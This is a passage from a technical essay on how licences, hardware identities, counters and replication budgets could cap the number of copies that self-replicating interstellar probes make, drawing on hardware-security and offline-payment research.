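Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy would take 100 billion replications. If each licence used a random 128-bit nonce, the chance of any match among them would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. Someone who had collected all 100 billion old licences, and could make a verifier draw a billion new nonces every second, would still wait about 100 billion years on average for a match. With 64-bit nonces, the same 100 billion licences would include about 270 matching pairs.

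These estimates assume that verifiers draw their numbers independently, which is easy to get wrong in a machine that copies itself. Many computers calculate random-looking numbers from a stored starting value, called a seed. If a parent copies its entire memory, including the seed, into two daughters, both will produce the same sequence of nonces, and one licence will work in both. Petrie's block avoids this by taking its numbers from physical noise in a small electronic circuit, and can combine several such sources in case one is faulty. Petrie acknowledges that it is hard to check that a random number generator works properly, and so suggests that some blocks use counters instead.

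### Random nonces over interstellar distances

Nobody can sign a random nonce before it exists, so every licence requires a message to the signer and a reply. On Earth this adds little delay. IETF's *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (2024), a draft standard for devices that report on their own condition when they apply for a certificate, notes that obtaining a nonce first takes one additional round trip. Such exchanges are harder in space, where contacts are short and distance delays replies. Partly for these reasons, CCSDS rejects the practice, common on Earth, of negotiating security settings at the start of a connection.

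A daughter probe's verifier could generate its nonce just before launch, and the parent could send it to the signer at once. The timing is then the same as for a distant registry, and the licence may arrive before the daughter is ready to build. If the verifier waits until it reaches the new star, the request can't go out until the flight is over. With a 10-light-year flight and 500 years of preparation, the signer could be up to 295 light-years from the parent without causing a delay if the verifier generates the nonce at launch, but only 240 if it waits until arrival.

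The nonce can't be generated much earlier, because the verifier that generates it must exist first. A parent could choose a nonce for a future granddaughter, but that number would be ordinary data, and a dishonest builder could install it in several granddaughters. One licence would then work in all of them. Random nonces therefore rule out requesting licences many generations ahead, which would otherwise be a way to use a registry thousands of light-years away.

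The alternative is to put a signer nearby, either in the same star system or on the probe itself. This removes most of the delay, but anyone who controls the signer can obtain a licence for every nonce that the local verifiers produce. Although each licence would work only once, the issuer would need some other way to limit how many the signer grants.

### Predictable nonces

A nonce made from an identity and a counter avoids the wait because the issuer can work it out in advance. If a verifier has the identity 4711, its first three nonces might be 4711-1, 4711-2 and 4711-3. The issuer can sign a licence for each before launch, and the probe can carry all three licences and replicate without contacting anyone. The issuer can also sign licences for probes that do not yet exist, provided it decides their identities.

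These nonces are not random, and they do not need to be random to prevent reuse. In an internet draft about encryption, McGrew distinguishes algorithms that need unpredictable starting values from those that only need each value to be different. This kind of licence check only needs different values, because an attacker who can predict the next nonce still cannot sign a licence for it.

A predictable nonce is close to an issuer's serial number, because the issuer can write either without hearing from the probe. The important difference is that a licence with the nonce also identifies its verifier. Any verifier without a 7 on its list will accept licence 7, but only verifier 4711 will accept licence 4711-7. Petrie's 2024 design also combines an identity with a number. Each licence names one chip, and its number must be higher than any that chip has used. Petrie points out that without the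 chip's identity, one licence could serve thousands of chips.

Under the 2024 rule, a chip can skip a lost licence and use the next one. The other design requires an exact match with the verifier's next nonce, so losing 4711-2 makes 4711-3 useless until a replacement arrives, which could take decades. The 2024 rule seems better for probes, since it allows for lost licences and still prevents any number from working twice.

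Safety now depends on each verifier having a unique identity and a counter that never goes backwards. If five verifiers all have the identity 4711, a copied licence can work five times. If the counter goes back from 7 to 6, licence 4711-7 becomes usable again. Petrie's 2025 design stores the count in antifuses, memory cells that a circuit can write only once, and Petrie estimates that 2,000 of them would cover daily licences for five years. A probe that built one daughter every 500 years, as in Freitas's design, would need only a hundred cells for 50,000 years, though the cells would have to last that long.

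A verifier that uses random nonces does not need a unique identity or a permanent counter, but it must still erase each used nonce from its memory for good. If it restores a backup in which a used nonce is still pending, the old licence will match again.

A random nonce also shows that the issuer signed the licence after the verifier made its request. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026) similarly uses nonces so that whoever checks a device's report can tell that the device produced it for the current transaction. An issuer that signs random nonces can therefore stop replication by refusing further requests, although probes that already hold licences can still use them. An issuer that has signed a thousand years of predictable nonces in advance can no longer stop replication this way. It could send out cancellations, but any probe that had not received one would continue to build.

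## Binding a licence to one probe's hardware

Licences signed in advance require each probe to have a unique identity, which a serial number in memory cannot guarantee. In *Hardware Metering*, a survey of ways to keep track of chips after manufacture, Koushanfar notes that a factory can write the same number into as many chips as it likes. It can also repeat a number burned into fuses, though this would be harder for ordinary customers. A parent probe is the factory for its daughters, so it could give all of them the identity 4711.

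### Keys made inside the chip

*Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes identifying a chip from authenticating it. A number can identify a chip, but anyone can repeat the number, so the chip needs a secret to authenticate itself. This secret is usually a private key, and a licence could be bound to that key.

1. When the verifier chip first powers up, it draws a random number from physical noise and computes a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip.
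2. The manufacturer reads out the public key and signs a certificate stating that it belongs to a genuine verifier.
3. The issuer checks the certificate and writes the public key into the licence, in place of the number 4711.
4. When somebody presents the licence, the verifier has its own key circuit sign a random number, then tests the result against the public key in the licence.
5. If that test succeeds, the verifier checks the issuer's signature and the licence's number as before.

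A copied licence fails at step 4 in any other probe because that probe's chip holds a different private key. *Offline Hardware/Software Authentication for Reconfigurable Platforms* (Simpson and Schaumont, 2006) lists what a trusted platform module, a standard security chip for computers, needs for this kind of work: protected permanent memory, a random number source, and circuits for hashing, generating keys and signing.

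The certificate is only as reliable as the manufacturer. A public key doesn't show whether the matching private key is in one chip or in fifty, so the issuer has to trust whoever was present when the chip generated the pair. The chip must also keep the private key secret from its owner. Gassend and colleagues describe strong tamper resistance as expensive and difficult, and attackers have cloned smartcards by extracting their keys.

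Probes carry a risk that smartcards do not. A parent that fills its daughter's memory by copying its own could accidentally pass on its private key, just as it could pass on a random seed. Both probes could then use every licence that names the parent.

### Identities that nobody chose

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a device whose responses to inputs, called challenges, depend on tiny variations that the manufacturer cannot control. It removes the need to store a key. Gassend and colleagues require a PUF to be easy to use but hard to characterise, so that someone who has made a limited number of measurements can still predict almost nothing about its response to a new challenge. They call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if even its maker cannot produce two alike. Probes need that property because the parent probe makes the PUFs for its offspring.

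Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside most processors, makes a convenient PUF. Each cell stores one bit in a pair of circuits that work against each other. When the power comes on, slight differences between their transistors determine whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs even between chips of the same design.

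Two measurements show how well this works. The error rate is the share of bits that change between readings of the same chip, and it should be low. Uniqueness is the share of bits that differ between two chips, and it should be near 50 per cent, the share expected for two random strings.

Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues (2012), in *PUFs*, tested five types of PUF on 96 specially made chips, and SRAM was one of the two best types. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, switched 16 hobbyist circuit boards on and off about ten times a minute for two years. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, compared 14 units each of two closely related microcontroller models against reference readings taken at 25 °C.

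| Study of SRAM | Conditions | Error rate | Difference between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenbeisser and colleagues | −40 to +85 °C | below 10% | about 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | room temperature, two years | 2.49%, rising to 2.97% | 46.8% |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | 10 to 50 °C | 3.9% to 7.7% on average | close to 50% for the noisier model |

*DUFT* (2026) reports a smaller difference between chips, only 41 to 42 per cent, and attributes this to a poor set of samples.

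A cryptographic key must be exactly right every time, so the chip has to remove the errors. A procedure called a fuzzy extractor does this, usually with an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings (codewords) so unlike one another that a damaged one is still recognisable. In a common version, the chip takes a first reading *w*, picks a random codeword *c* and stores only

*h* = *w* ⊕ *c*,

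where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Later, the chip takes a new reading *w*′ and computes

*w*′ ⊕ *h* = *c* ⊕ (*w* ⊕ *w*′).

The result is the codeword *c* with an error wherever the two readings disagree. The chip corrects the errors and derives its key from *c*. A well-designed *h* gives a thief too little information to work out the key, so the chip can keep *h* in ordinary memory.

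This also works against a parent that copies its whole memory into its daughter. The daughter receives *h*, but its own chip powers up with a different pattern. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, a 1,000-bit reading of the parent's chip would have about 30 wrong bits after two years, and a reading of the daughter's would have about 468. Wang and colleagues say that codes can correct error rates of up to 25 per cent, so the parent would recover its key and the daughter would not.

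With too little error correction, a probe may be unable to recover its key, and no verifier will then accept its licences. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested a different kind of fuzzy extractor on 128-bit readings. When it tolerated five wrong bits, it worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C. Tolerating eight fixed this but increased the stored data from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes, and they concluded that ordinary error-correcting codes are more practical.

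Age is a bigger worry than temperature. The error rate that Wang and colleagues measured rose by 0.48 percentage points in two years. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 25 per cent after about 94 years, while the probe in Freitas's design needs 500 years just to build its factory. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because the rise slowed after the first year, but two years of data are weak evidence about millennia. Wang and colleagues also work for a company that sells the technology. This kind of ageing affects transistors while they are switched on, so a verifier that stayed off most of the time should last longer. It could also occasionally compute a fresh *h* while it could still recover *c*.

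A PUF makes it hard to build two identical chips, but a dishonest parent could install a device that imitates the original chip. Katzenbeisser and colleagues note that researchers have modelled some types of PUF in software, and in their own tests they found one of the five types far too predictable for demanding uses.

### Chip designers who do not trust the factory

Chip designers have a similar problem with their manufacturers. Most send their designs to an outside factory, which can make extra chips and sell them. Techniques for counting the chips are called hardware metering. In passive metering, each chip has an identity that the designer can look up in a database. In active metering, each chip does not work until the designer unlocks it.

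Alkabani and Koushanfar (2007) introduced the first active scheme in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*. It changes the chip's control circuit, which moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs. The designer adds a huge number of extra states, and only certain input sequences lead from these to the working states.

1. The factory makes a chip. When it powers up, a small circuit that is sensitive to manufacturing variation puts it in a state that depends on that particular chip.
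2. The factory reads the state and sends it to the designer.
3. The designer, who alone has the map of the states, works out which inputs lead from there to the working states, and returns them as an unlocking code.
4. The factory stores the code on the chip, which uses it at every start.

Each chip starts in a different state, so a code that unlocks one does not unlock another. The factory can make extra chips, but they stay locked unless it requests codes for them, and the designer can use those requests to count the chips the factory has made.

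If the design needs 100 states and the circuit has room for 2<sup>30</sup>, the chance that a chip starts in a working state is below one in ten million. Preventing two chips from sharing a starting state takes more bits. By the formula for matching nonces, a million chips with 30-bit starting states would include about 470 matching pairs. With 64 bits, the chance of any match would be about three in 100 million. Alkabani and Koushanfar tested the scheme on standard benchmark designs with no more than 18 added bits, and found that it had little effect on area, power or speed. The identity circuit they adopted produced the same value every time for only 96 per cent of its bits, so the lock also has to tolerate errors.

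Koushanfar's *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (2012) later added formal security proofs. A related technique, logic locking, adds circuits that give wrong results until the chip holds the right key. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) describes a locked ARM-based processor, made by a commercial factory in Singapore, that hangs without its key.

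These locks have worked on real chips, but some have been broken. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed a wide range of locking techniques and of attacks on them. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) cites a 2019 scheme called CAS-Lock and a 2021 paper on breaking it. A factory that takes several years to break a lock may gain little if the chip is obsolete by then, but a parent probe could spend centuries breaking one and its daughters would still be worth building.

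Some features of metering suit probes better than others. In logic locking, the designer loads the key after the chips come back from the factory, which is impossible if the factory is at another star. The 2007 scheme works at a distance but relies on keeping the map of the states secret from a factory that has the full layout. A verifier that accepts only the issuer's signature on its own reading would need no secret in the blueprint. Designers could still build the lock into the control circuits, as in metering, so that a builder who does not fully understand the design cannot simply leave it out.

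### The daughter that does not exist yet

All these methods depend on enrolment, in which somebody records the new chip's public key or PUF response. On Earth this usually happens in the factory. Simpson and Schaumont wanted to guard against a factory making too many chips, so in their design a trusted company, rather than the factory, collects the chips' responses. Software suppliers then encrypt each copy of their software with a response that only one chip can produce. That chip can run its copy offline indefinitely, but a chip missing from the company's database gets no software.

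Only the parent probe can physically access a new chip at another star, and that parent might be making too many probes. If the issuer signs the licence before construction begins, no chip exists yet to enrol. The issuer could instead name the parent in the licence, approve each daughter once its chip exists, or have the crucial chip made at home before launch.

### Naming the parent

The simplest of these licences permits the probe with public key *P* to build its daughter number 3. As with a predictable-nonce licence, the issuer can sign a hundred before launch, copies fail in other probes, and the parent needs a reliable counter so that it cannot use number 3 twice.

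The daughter needs its own identity before it can reproduce. Once its chip has generated a public key *Q*, the parent's verifier can sign a certificate stating that *Q* belongs to the third daughter of *P*. A licence made out to "the third daughter of *P*" will then work in the probe that holds *Q*, even if the issuer signed it centuries earlier. A thirteenth-generation probe would carry 13 of these certificates, and a verifier could check the whole chain without contacting anyone.

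A parent might certify two chips as its third daughter, and both could then use every licence meant for that branch. If every parent in the line did the same, a licence intended for one thirteenth-generation probe would work in 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, probes.

The probe has to carry one short message for each permitted daughter. When the messages run out, it can request more and wait for a round trip at the speed of light. The issuer can also send new licences without a request, because it already knows which probe to name.

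### Approving the finished daughter

Alkabani and Koushanfar's procedure would need few changes for a probe. The parent builds the daughter's verifier in a locked state and sends the verifier's public key or PUF response to the issuer. The issuer signs the key or response and sends it back. The daughter unlocks only if the signed value matches its own.

The parent can copy the approval freely, but it works on only one chip. This scheme also depends much less on the parent's memory. If the parent restores an old backup, loses the record of its first daughter and builds a second, the second has a different measurement and stays locked until the issuer approves it separately. The issuer can therefore limit the number of working daughters by counting the approvals it signs.

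The drawback is the round trip to the issuer, which cannot begin until the chip exists. However, the parent can make the chip first and build the rest of the daughter while it waits. In Freitas's design, each daughter takes 500 years to build, so the answer would arrive in time from an issuer up to 250 light-years away. A parent could extend this range by making a stock of chips early and having them approved in advance. If the lock prevents only the daughter's own reproduction, the issuer can also send the approval straight to the daughter's destination, like a registry's answer.

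The issuer still receives only a number, so it cannot tell whether the measurement came from a genuine new chip or from an imitation that the parent could install in several daughters. The parent's verifier could inspect the chip and countersign the measurement, but then the issuer has to trust every ancestor's verifier again. If the issuer stops answering, the parent can use any approvals it already holds, but every later daughter will stay locked.

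### Shipping a part that only the origin can make

The vitamin architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe can also limit the number of copies. If every daughter needs one part, or vitamin, from the origin, a shipment of *N* vitamins allows at most *N* copies. Each vitamin is in effect a physical licence, because a parent that installs it in a daughter no longer has it.

Vitamins are common in existing machines. The RepRap project, which develops 3D printers that make their own parts, lists motors, power supplies and electronic chips in *Category:Vitamin* among the things its printers cannot make. Vitamins can also be very small. Freitas and Merkle describe a molecular assembler of 203,908,873 atoms, of which only 60 (30 silicon and 30 tin) would have to be supplied as vitamins. In *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, Sitaker (2016) suggests withholding one last component, such as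 a fuse, and having a person install it in each finished robot.

The difficulty is finding something that replicators cannot obtain for themselves. Freitas and Merkle give the example of gut bacteria engineered so that they could not make thymidine, a component of DNA. These bacteria die within 72 hours outside the gut, where there is no thymidine. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose lunar replicators that need sodium and chlorine from Earth and metals from a central store on the Moon. They acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work between stars either, because other planetary systems contain the same chemical elements, so an interstellar vitamin has to be something that is hard to make from them.

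The verifier chip is a good part to bind a licence to. If the origin makes all the verifier chips before launch, each can generate its key and receive its certificate there, so the issuer can address a licence to a daughter that has not been built yet. The limit would hold even if the probes learned to make chips. A parent might build a physically perfect verifier, but it could not forge the origin's certificate, so it would have to extract a private key from a genuine chip. Using a part that contains a quantum state that is physically impossible to copy would remove even that possibility.

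*N* parts limit how many daughters can work at once, but not how many are ever built, because a parent could take the part out of a wrecked daughter and reuse it. To limit the total, the issuer needs a part that stops working when removed.

The first probe would also have to carry all the parts its descendants need. A family that doubles for 13 generations needs 8,191 of them, which would weigh 82 kilograms at ten grams each. The 100 billion replications that Wiley estimates for the whole Galaxy would need a million tonnes. Bare pieces of silicon, one millimetre square and a tenth of a millimetre thick, would reduce this to about 23 tonnes, a small addition to the 443-tonne package in Freitas's design. But some of them would spend millions of years in storage before use.

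When the stock runs out, replication stops, even if the issuer wants it to continue. A new signed licence could reach a probe 100 light-years away in a century, but a shipment of parts travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a thousand years. Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply hubs become bottlenecks as replicators multiply, and in the family above, the thirteenth generation alone would need 4,096 parts. The issuer can also retransmit a lost licence, whereas a crash may destroy all the parts a probe was carrying for its descendants.

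## Counters that record a licence as used

A licence that names one probe works only for that probe, but the probe could use it repeatedly if nothing recorded the first use. The probe's verifier needs a record that survives power cuts and repairs and that nobody can roll back. Engineers usually build this as a monotonic counter, a stored number that can change in only one direction.

According to *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), such a counter needs only two commands, one to read the number and one to raise it. The number must survive a loss of power, and no series of commands may bring back an earlier value. The counter must carry out simultaneous commands one at a time. It should also sign each response with its own private key and include a nonce from the requester, so that a recorded response cannot pass for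 a current one.

When verifier 4711 accepts licence 4711-7, it raises its counter from 6 to 7 and unlocks the construction machinery. After that it refuses every copy of the licence, because 7 is no longer higher than the counter.

### Fuses and keys with a limited number of uses

The simplest way to stop a counter from going backwards is to make each step a lasting physical change. A strong current breaks a fuse, which no command can mend, or creates a permanent connection in one of Petrie's antifuses. A verifier with 100 fuses can record 100 licences. Rewritable memory can count much further, but it wears out. Sarmenta and colleagues mention that the standard for trusted platform modules lets manufacturers limit a counter to one increase every five seconds to avoid burning out its memory. Probes build so rarely that a small supply of fuses would last them a long time.

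Fuses alone do not restrain a probe that can make chips, because it can make another chip with all its fuses intact. The new chip cannot use a licence issued to the old chip's public key, so fuses work only when combined with a hardware identity.

Sarmenta and colleagues also tie counters to keys. A computer can store a trusted platform module's keys on its ordinary disk, encrypted so that only that chip can decrypt them. Normally the computer can make the chip use such a key any number of times. Under their proposal, each encrypted key also specifies which counter to use and the range of permitted values, and the computer's owner cannot change these settings. The chip raises the counter, checks that the new value is within the range, and only then signs or decrypts with the key. If a key has three permitted uses, the fourth request raises the counter to 4 and fails. All copies of the encrypted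 key depend on the same counter, so copying the key does not allow more uses.

Licences that name the parent rely on the parent's verifier to certify only one chip as, say, the parent's third daughter. The issuer could strengthen these licences by supplying a signing key for that certificate that works only once. The parent would then have to break into its own verifier to certify another chip as its third daughter. A single-use decryption key would be a weaker safeguard. If it unlocked part of the blueprint, for example, the probe could keep the decrypted text and reuse it.

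A probe with many such keys needs many counters, and protected memory is scarce. The standard of the time required only four counters per chip, and a computer could raise only one of them between restarts. Sarmenta and colleagues therefore keep the counters in ordinary memory and protect them with a hash tree. The computer hashes each counter's record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and the chip stores that final hash. To raise a counter, the computer gives the chip that counter's record and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches the stored hash, the chip raises the counter and stores the new final hash. If someone substituted an old record, the result would not match and the chip would reject it.

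With four billion counters, each operation needs only 32 of these other hashes, or 640 bytes. Existing chips lacked the necessary command, so Sarmenta and colleagues could not measure the speed, but they estimated about 1.7 seconds per operation. The design would suit a probe because only one short number and the chip's keys would have to be protected for thousands of years.

### Marking before or after building

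The verifier has to mark the licence as used and let the parent build a daughter, but it cannot do both at once, and the power may fail in between. If it marks the licence first, a power failure leaves a used licence and no daughter. If it marks the licence afterwards, a power failure leaves a daughter and a licence that still looks unused, so the parent can build a second daughter when it restarts.

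If all crashes were accidents, the two errors would be about the same size. Suppose the chance of a crash between the two steps is 5 per cent. Marking the licence first gives an average of 0.95 daughters per licence. Marking it afterwards gives 1 + 0.05 + 0.05<sup>2</sup> + …, or about 1.05, because the repeat can crash as well. A family that should grow to 8,192 probes by doubling for 13 generations would reach about 5,900 with the first method and about 11,500 with the second.

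But an operator can also cut the power on purpose. If the verifier marks the licence as used only after the parent finishes a daughter, the operator can cut the power just before the marking each time and obtain any number of daughters from one licence. Marking the licence first enforces the limit, because cutting the power then only wastes a licence. The issuer can grant a few spare licences to make up for accidental power cuts, and the number of daughters still cannot exceed the number of licences.

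Marking the licence as used before construction starts causes a problem when construction is slow. A daughter takes 500 years to build in Freitas's design, and a power cut during that time would waste the licence if every restart required a new one. But if the verifier let construction resume without a new licence, the parent could start a second daughter and present it as the first. The verifier can avoid both problems by recording which daughter the licence was for.

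1. The parent makes the daughter's verifier chip, which generates a public key *Q*.
2. The parent's verifier raises its counter and, in the same operation, records that licence 7 belongs to *Q*.
3. It unlocks construction and signs an activation message that works only in the chip with key *Q*.
4. After a crash, it reads the record and repeats step 3 for *Q*. It refuses to do so for any other chip.

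The parent can repeat the last step as often as it needs to, because only one chip can use the message. If that chip breaks, the licence is lost. The method also depends on the parent making a genuine chip rather than an imitation whose key it could install in several daughters.

The power can also fail while the counter is changing. In Sarmenta and colleagues' hash-tree scheme, the user can read the counter after a restart to see whether the increase took effect. This works only if an interrupted operation leaves either the old value or the new one. They point out that the standard did not guarantee this, although extra hardware could make it very likely. A licence verifier should treat any unclear value, such as a half-broken fuse, as a used licence.

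### Why backups conflict with single use

A counter that only counts up is useless if somebody can restore its memory to an earlier state. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel, 2026) describes this attack, called a rollback, on digital money. The owner of a wallet spends some money, returns the wallet's memory and software to their state before the payment, and spends the same money again. The paper distinguishes this from cloning, in which the owner makes identical copies of the wallet and spends the same money from each.

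Routine maintenance could cause a rollback in a probe, because restoring a backup made before the probe used licence 7 makes that licence look unused again.

The obvious remedy is to leave the counter out of the backup. The restored software then has no record of the daughter, but the counter is still at 7, so the verifier refuses the licence. With a hash tree, the probe can back up the counters, but the chip accepts only the latest version. An older version does not match the hash in the chip, so the chip rejects all the counters in it, including those for licences the probe has never used.

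If the probe loses the latest version, it can have the chip clear the counters and start new ones. Old keys stay invalid because Sarmenta and colleagues include a random number in each new counter's identity, and an old key refers to the old counter. The electricity meters that accepted old tokens after a reset lacked this protection, so they needed new keys.

The counter may also fail. A designer could put three counters in the verifier and trust the highest. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the latest mark, all three will lose it one time in a million. A verifier that trusted the majority would lose the mark about 300 times as often. However, if one counter jumps ahead by mistake, a verifier that trusts the highest value will cancel licences the probe has not used. Extra counters also offer little protection against an attacker who can reset all three together.

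Guiraud and colleagues, of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argue that part of this conflict has no solution. A payment system that rules out double spending offline cannot also give people their money back when they lose a device, because nobody can prove that a device was destroyed rather than hidden, and the bank cannot block a device that never reconnects. They cite another formulation, in which a system can have at most two of three properties: offline payments, no double spending, and money that survives the loss of the device.

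Suppose a probe reports that its verifier chip has failed with 20 unused licences and asks the issuer for 20 new ones on a spare chip. If the issuer agrees and the old chip still works, the probe can build 40 daughters. An issuer that wants a strict limit must therefore refuse to replace licences lost in a failed chip. It can reduce the loss by issuing ten licences to each of two chips from the start, so that one failure loses only ten.

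### Ellery's tail of memory cells

The most detailed published counter for self-replicating machines comes from Ellery's 2022 paper. It imitates telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides until the cell can no longer divide.

Ellery's machine keeps its blueprint in magnetic core memory, an old technology, used on the Apollo spacecraft, that stores each bit as the direction in which a small ring is magnetised. It is bulky but much less sensitive to radiation than modern chips. A tail of blank cells leads into the memory, with one cell for each generation the machine may still produce. Replication has four stages.

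1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter, normally set to two, controls how many daughters the parent builds in this generation.
3. The parent assembles blank hardware for a daughter, including a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies its memory into the daughter.

The parent has to shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing biological cell, it continues to exist after replication. It removes a memory cell before building the copy, so a crash wastes a generation instead of adding one. Ellery considers physical removal more robust than changing a stored number. Removal also suits core memory, where reading a cell erases it and the machine must write the value back. A power cut between the read and the rewrite could change a stored number, but it could not restore a missing cell.

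With two daughters per generation and 13 generations, Ellery's population formula, (1 + *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, gives 3<sup>13</sup> = 1,594,323 machines, close to the paper's 1.5 million. For 24 generations, the paper gives 424 billion, but 3<sup>24</sup> is about 282 billion. The paper's figure may be the sum of the populations of generations 0 to 24, which is about 424 billion. That sum would count surviving machines again in every later generation.

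Ellery acknowledges that the second counter is the weak point. If it sticks, the parent can keep repeating stages 3 and 4 without returning to stage 1, and its tail never shortens. Ellery compares this to cancer. Even a small error would matter, because with three daughters per generation instead of two, 24 generations would produce 4<sup>24</sup> machines, or about 281 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many.

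As a last defence, Ellery proposes a stored computer virus that starts when the parent begins a third daughter in one generation. It would disable the machine by overwriting the settings of its neural networks. Ellery considered setting all the connections to zero, but thin metal whiskers can grow in electronic hardware and might reconnect the circuits. The virus depends on a trigger that detects the third daughter, so it helps only if that trigger does not fail along with the second counter.

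A simpler design would remove one cell for every daughter and have no second counter. Ellery says the mechanism is reliable with one daughter per generation, but prefers two because the population then grows more per generation. This advantage largely disappears if a parent builds its daughters one at a time, because its building speed depends on the factory and the tail only determines when it must stop. A tail of *k* cells would allow 2<sup>*k*</sup> machines, so 38 cells would allow about 275 billion, close to the total for Ellery's 24 generations.

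Neither version stops a parent that can make new memory cells from adding a cell to its own tail or giving a daughter a longer tail. The tail carries no signature, so nobody can tell an original cell from a replacement. The tail protects well against lost data and restored backups, but a counter inside a chip whose private key the issuer recognises would make a deliberate cheat easier to stop.

### Secure elements and the offline digital euro

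Most experience with such tamper-resistant chips, called secure elements, comes from payment systems, where the chip can be in a bank card or a phone. In an offline payment, the two devices can communicate only with each other, so the recipient must rely on the payer's chip to lower its balance and not spend the same money again.

The digital euro would be a very large test of this approach, but it does not exist yet. The European Parliament's version of the law covers both online and offline payments, according to Gestión's *Eurocámara da luz verde para la negociación final con los países* (2026). Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reported that negotiators postponed an agreement on the law in November 2026. The European Central Bank plans a pilot with 36 payment providers in the second half of 2027, according to Basis Desk's *ECB Sets 2027 Digital Euro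 Pilot in Progress Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) gives 2029 as a possible issue date if the law passes.

Guiraud and colleagues conclude that an offline currency needs secure hardware or something equivalent. Digital signatures stop outsiders from spending someone else's money, but an owner can still sign two payments with the same money. Secure hardware is meant to remove that advantage, so that an owner would have to break the cryptography to cheat, just as a stranger would.

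They also stress that the hardware protects the balance and software of one wallet but does not give all the wallets a common ledger. While the devices are offline, no chip can check what has happened on another. The CAP theorem places the same limit on messages between stars.

The lack of a common ledger matters less for licences that name one probe than it does for money. A coin passes from person to person, so its next recipient needs to know what earlier owners did with it. Licence 4711-7 never has to leave verifier 4711, which needs only its own counter to check it. But if the counter fails, no other record will reveal the error. A central bank can often discover double spending when the devices reconnect, whereas a probe's neighbours might never compare their records.

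Researchers have repeatedly defeated secure hardware. Guiraud and colleagues call for more research on chips that resist cloning and rollback, and warn that in most cases the manufacturer could double-spend on any scale. A central bank can choose its manufacturers and inspect their factories, but a probe's verifier comes from its parent unless the probe carries chips from the origin.

### When every probe has the same weakness

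In an opinion on the offline digital euro, Jager warns that when devices are identical, a method that defeats one can defeat them all. Probes would be an extreme case, because every daughter is built from a copy of the same blueprint. Error correction would make this worse, since it would preserve any design flaw along with the rest of the blueprint.

Such a flaw can cause trouble even without an attacker. The prepaid electricity meters all ran out of numbers on the same day because they all counted from the same date. If a verifier design's memory fails after 20,000 years, every verifier that lasts that long will have the same fault. Designers should therefore arrange the memory so that its most likely fault makes a licence look used. The family of probes would then die out gradually instead of growing without limit.

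An attacker who controls a probe also has the blueprint and can build any number of verifier chips to practise on. Each chip would have a different private key, but a technique for resetting the counter might work on all of them. The attacker could then send the technique to sister probes at the speed of light. The issuer could send out a corrected chip design just as quickly, but the old chips would remain in use until somebody replaced them, and an operator who wanted more daughters would have no reason to replace them.

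Giving different probes different chips could be worse than giving them all the same one. Suppose that there are 1,000 probes, and that any one design has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a weakness that an attacker will find. With a single design, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the attacker can defeat every probe. With 1,000 independent designs, about one probe will be vulnerable on average, and the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 63 per cent. A central bank would probably still prefer the variety, because it can absorb the loss from one broken type of card. But one probe with a defeated counter could build daughters that have no verifiers, and the sound verifiers elsewhere would not stop them.

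Variety within each probe is more useful. If every probe had two verifiers of different designs and started construction only when both agreed, an attacker would have to defeat both. With the same odds for each design, the chance of defeating both would be one in a million. That figure assumes the two designs have no weakness in common, which would be hard to ensure if they used the same kind of memory or came from the same engineers. The probe would also stop reproducing if either verifier broke.

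## Dividing licences in advance among probes and destinations

A counter stops a probe from using its own licences twice, but somebody still has to decide which licences each probe gets. The issuer can't easily do this for a family of probes that will spread for thousands of years. Instead, it can give the first probe a quota of copies for the family to divide as it grows, or it can assign each licence to a star. In both schemes, no two isolated probes hold the same right, so they don't need to agree on who may use it.

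### Replication budgets

A replication budget is a number of permitted copies that a probe holds and can divide among its daughters. Suppose the issuer signs a budget of *N* for the first probe. Every probe with a budget of *b* then follows these rules.

1. If *b* is zero, the verifier keeps the construction machinery locked.
2. Otherwise, the probe chooses a share *g* for its next daughter, anywhere from 0 to *b* − 1.
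3. Before construction starts, the verifier lowers the budget from *b* to *b* − 1 − *g*. One unit covers the daughter itself, and the other *g* units are for her to use.
4. The daughter starts with a budget of *g*, which the parent's verifier confirms in a signed message naming the daughter's key.

The family can never make more than *N* copies, which can be proved by induction. Let *C* be the number of copies made so far, counting each one from the moment its unit is deducted from a budget. Let *B* be the sum of all budgets, including any share in transit to a daughter. At the start, *C* = 0 and *B* = *N*, so *C* + *B* = *N*. Building a daughter raises *C* by one and lowers *B* by one, because the *g* units only move from parent to daughter. Losing a probe leaves *C* unchanged and lowers *B* by whatever the probe still held. *C* + *B* therefore never exceeds *N*, and since *B* cannot be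 negative, neither does *C*.

The proof never asks which of two events at different stars came first, a question that may have no answer.

A family with a budget of seven could develop like this:

| Event | Budgets afterwards | Copies made | Copies plus budgets |
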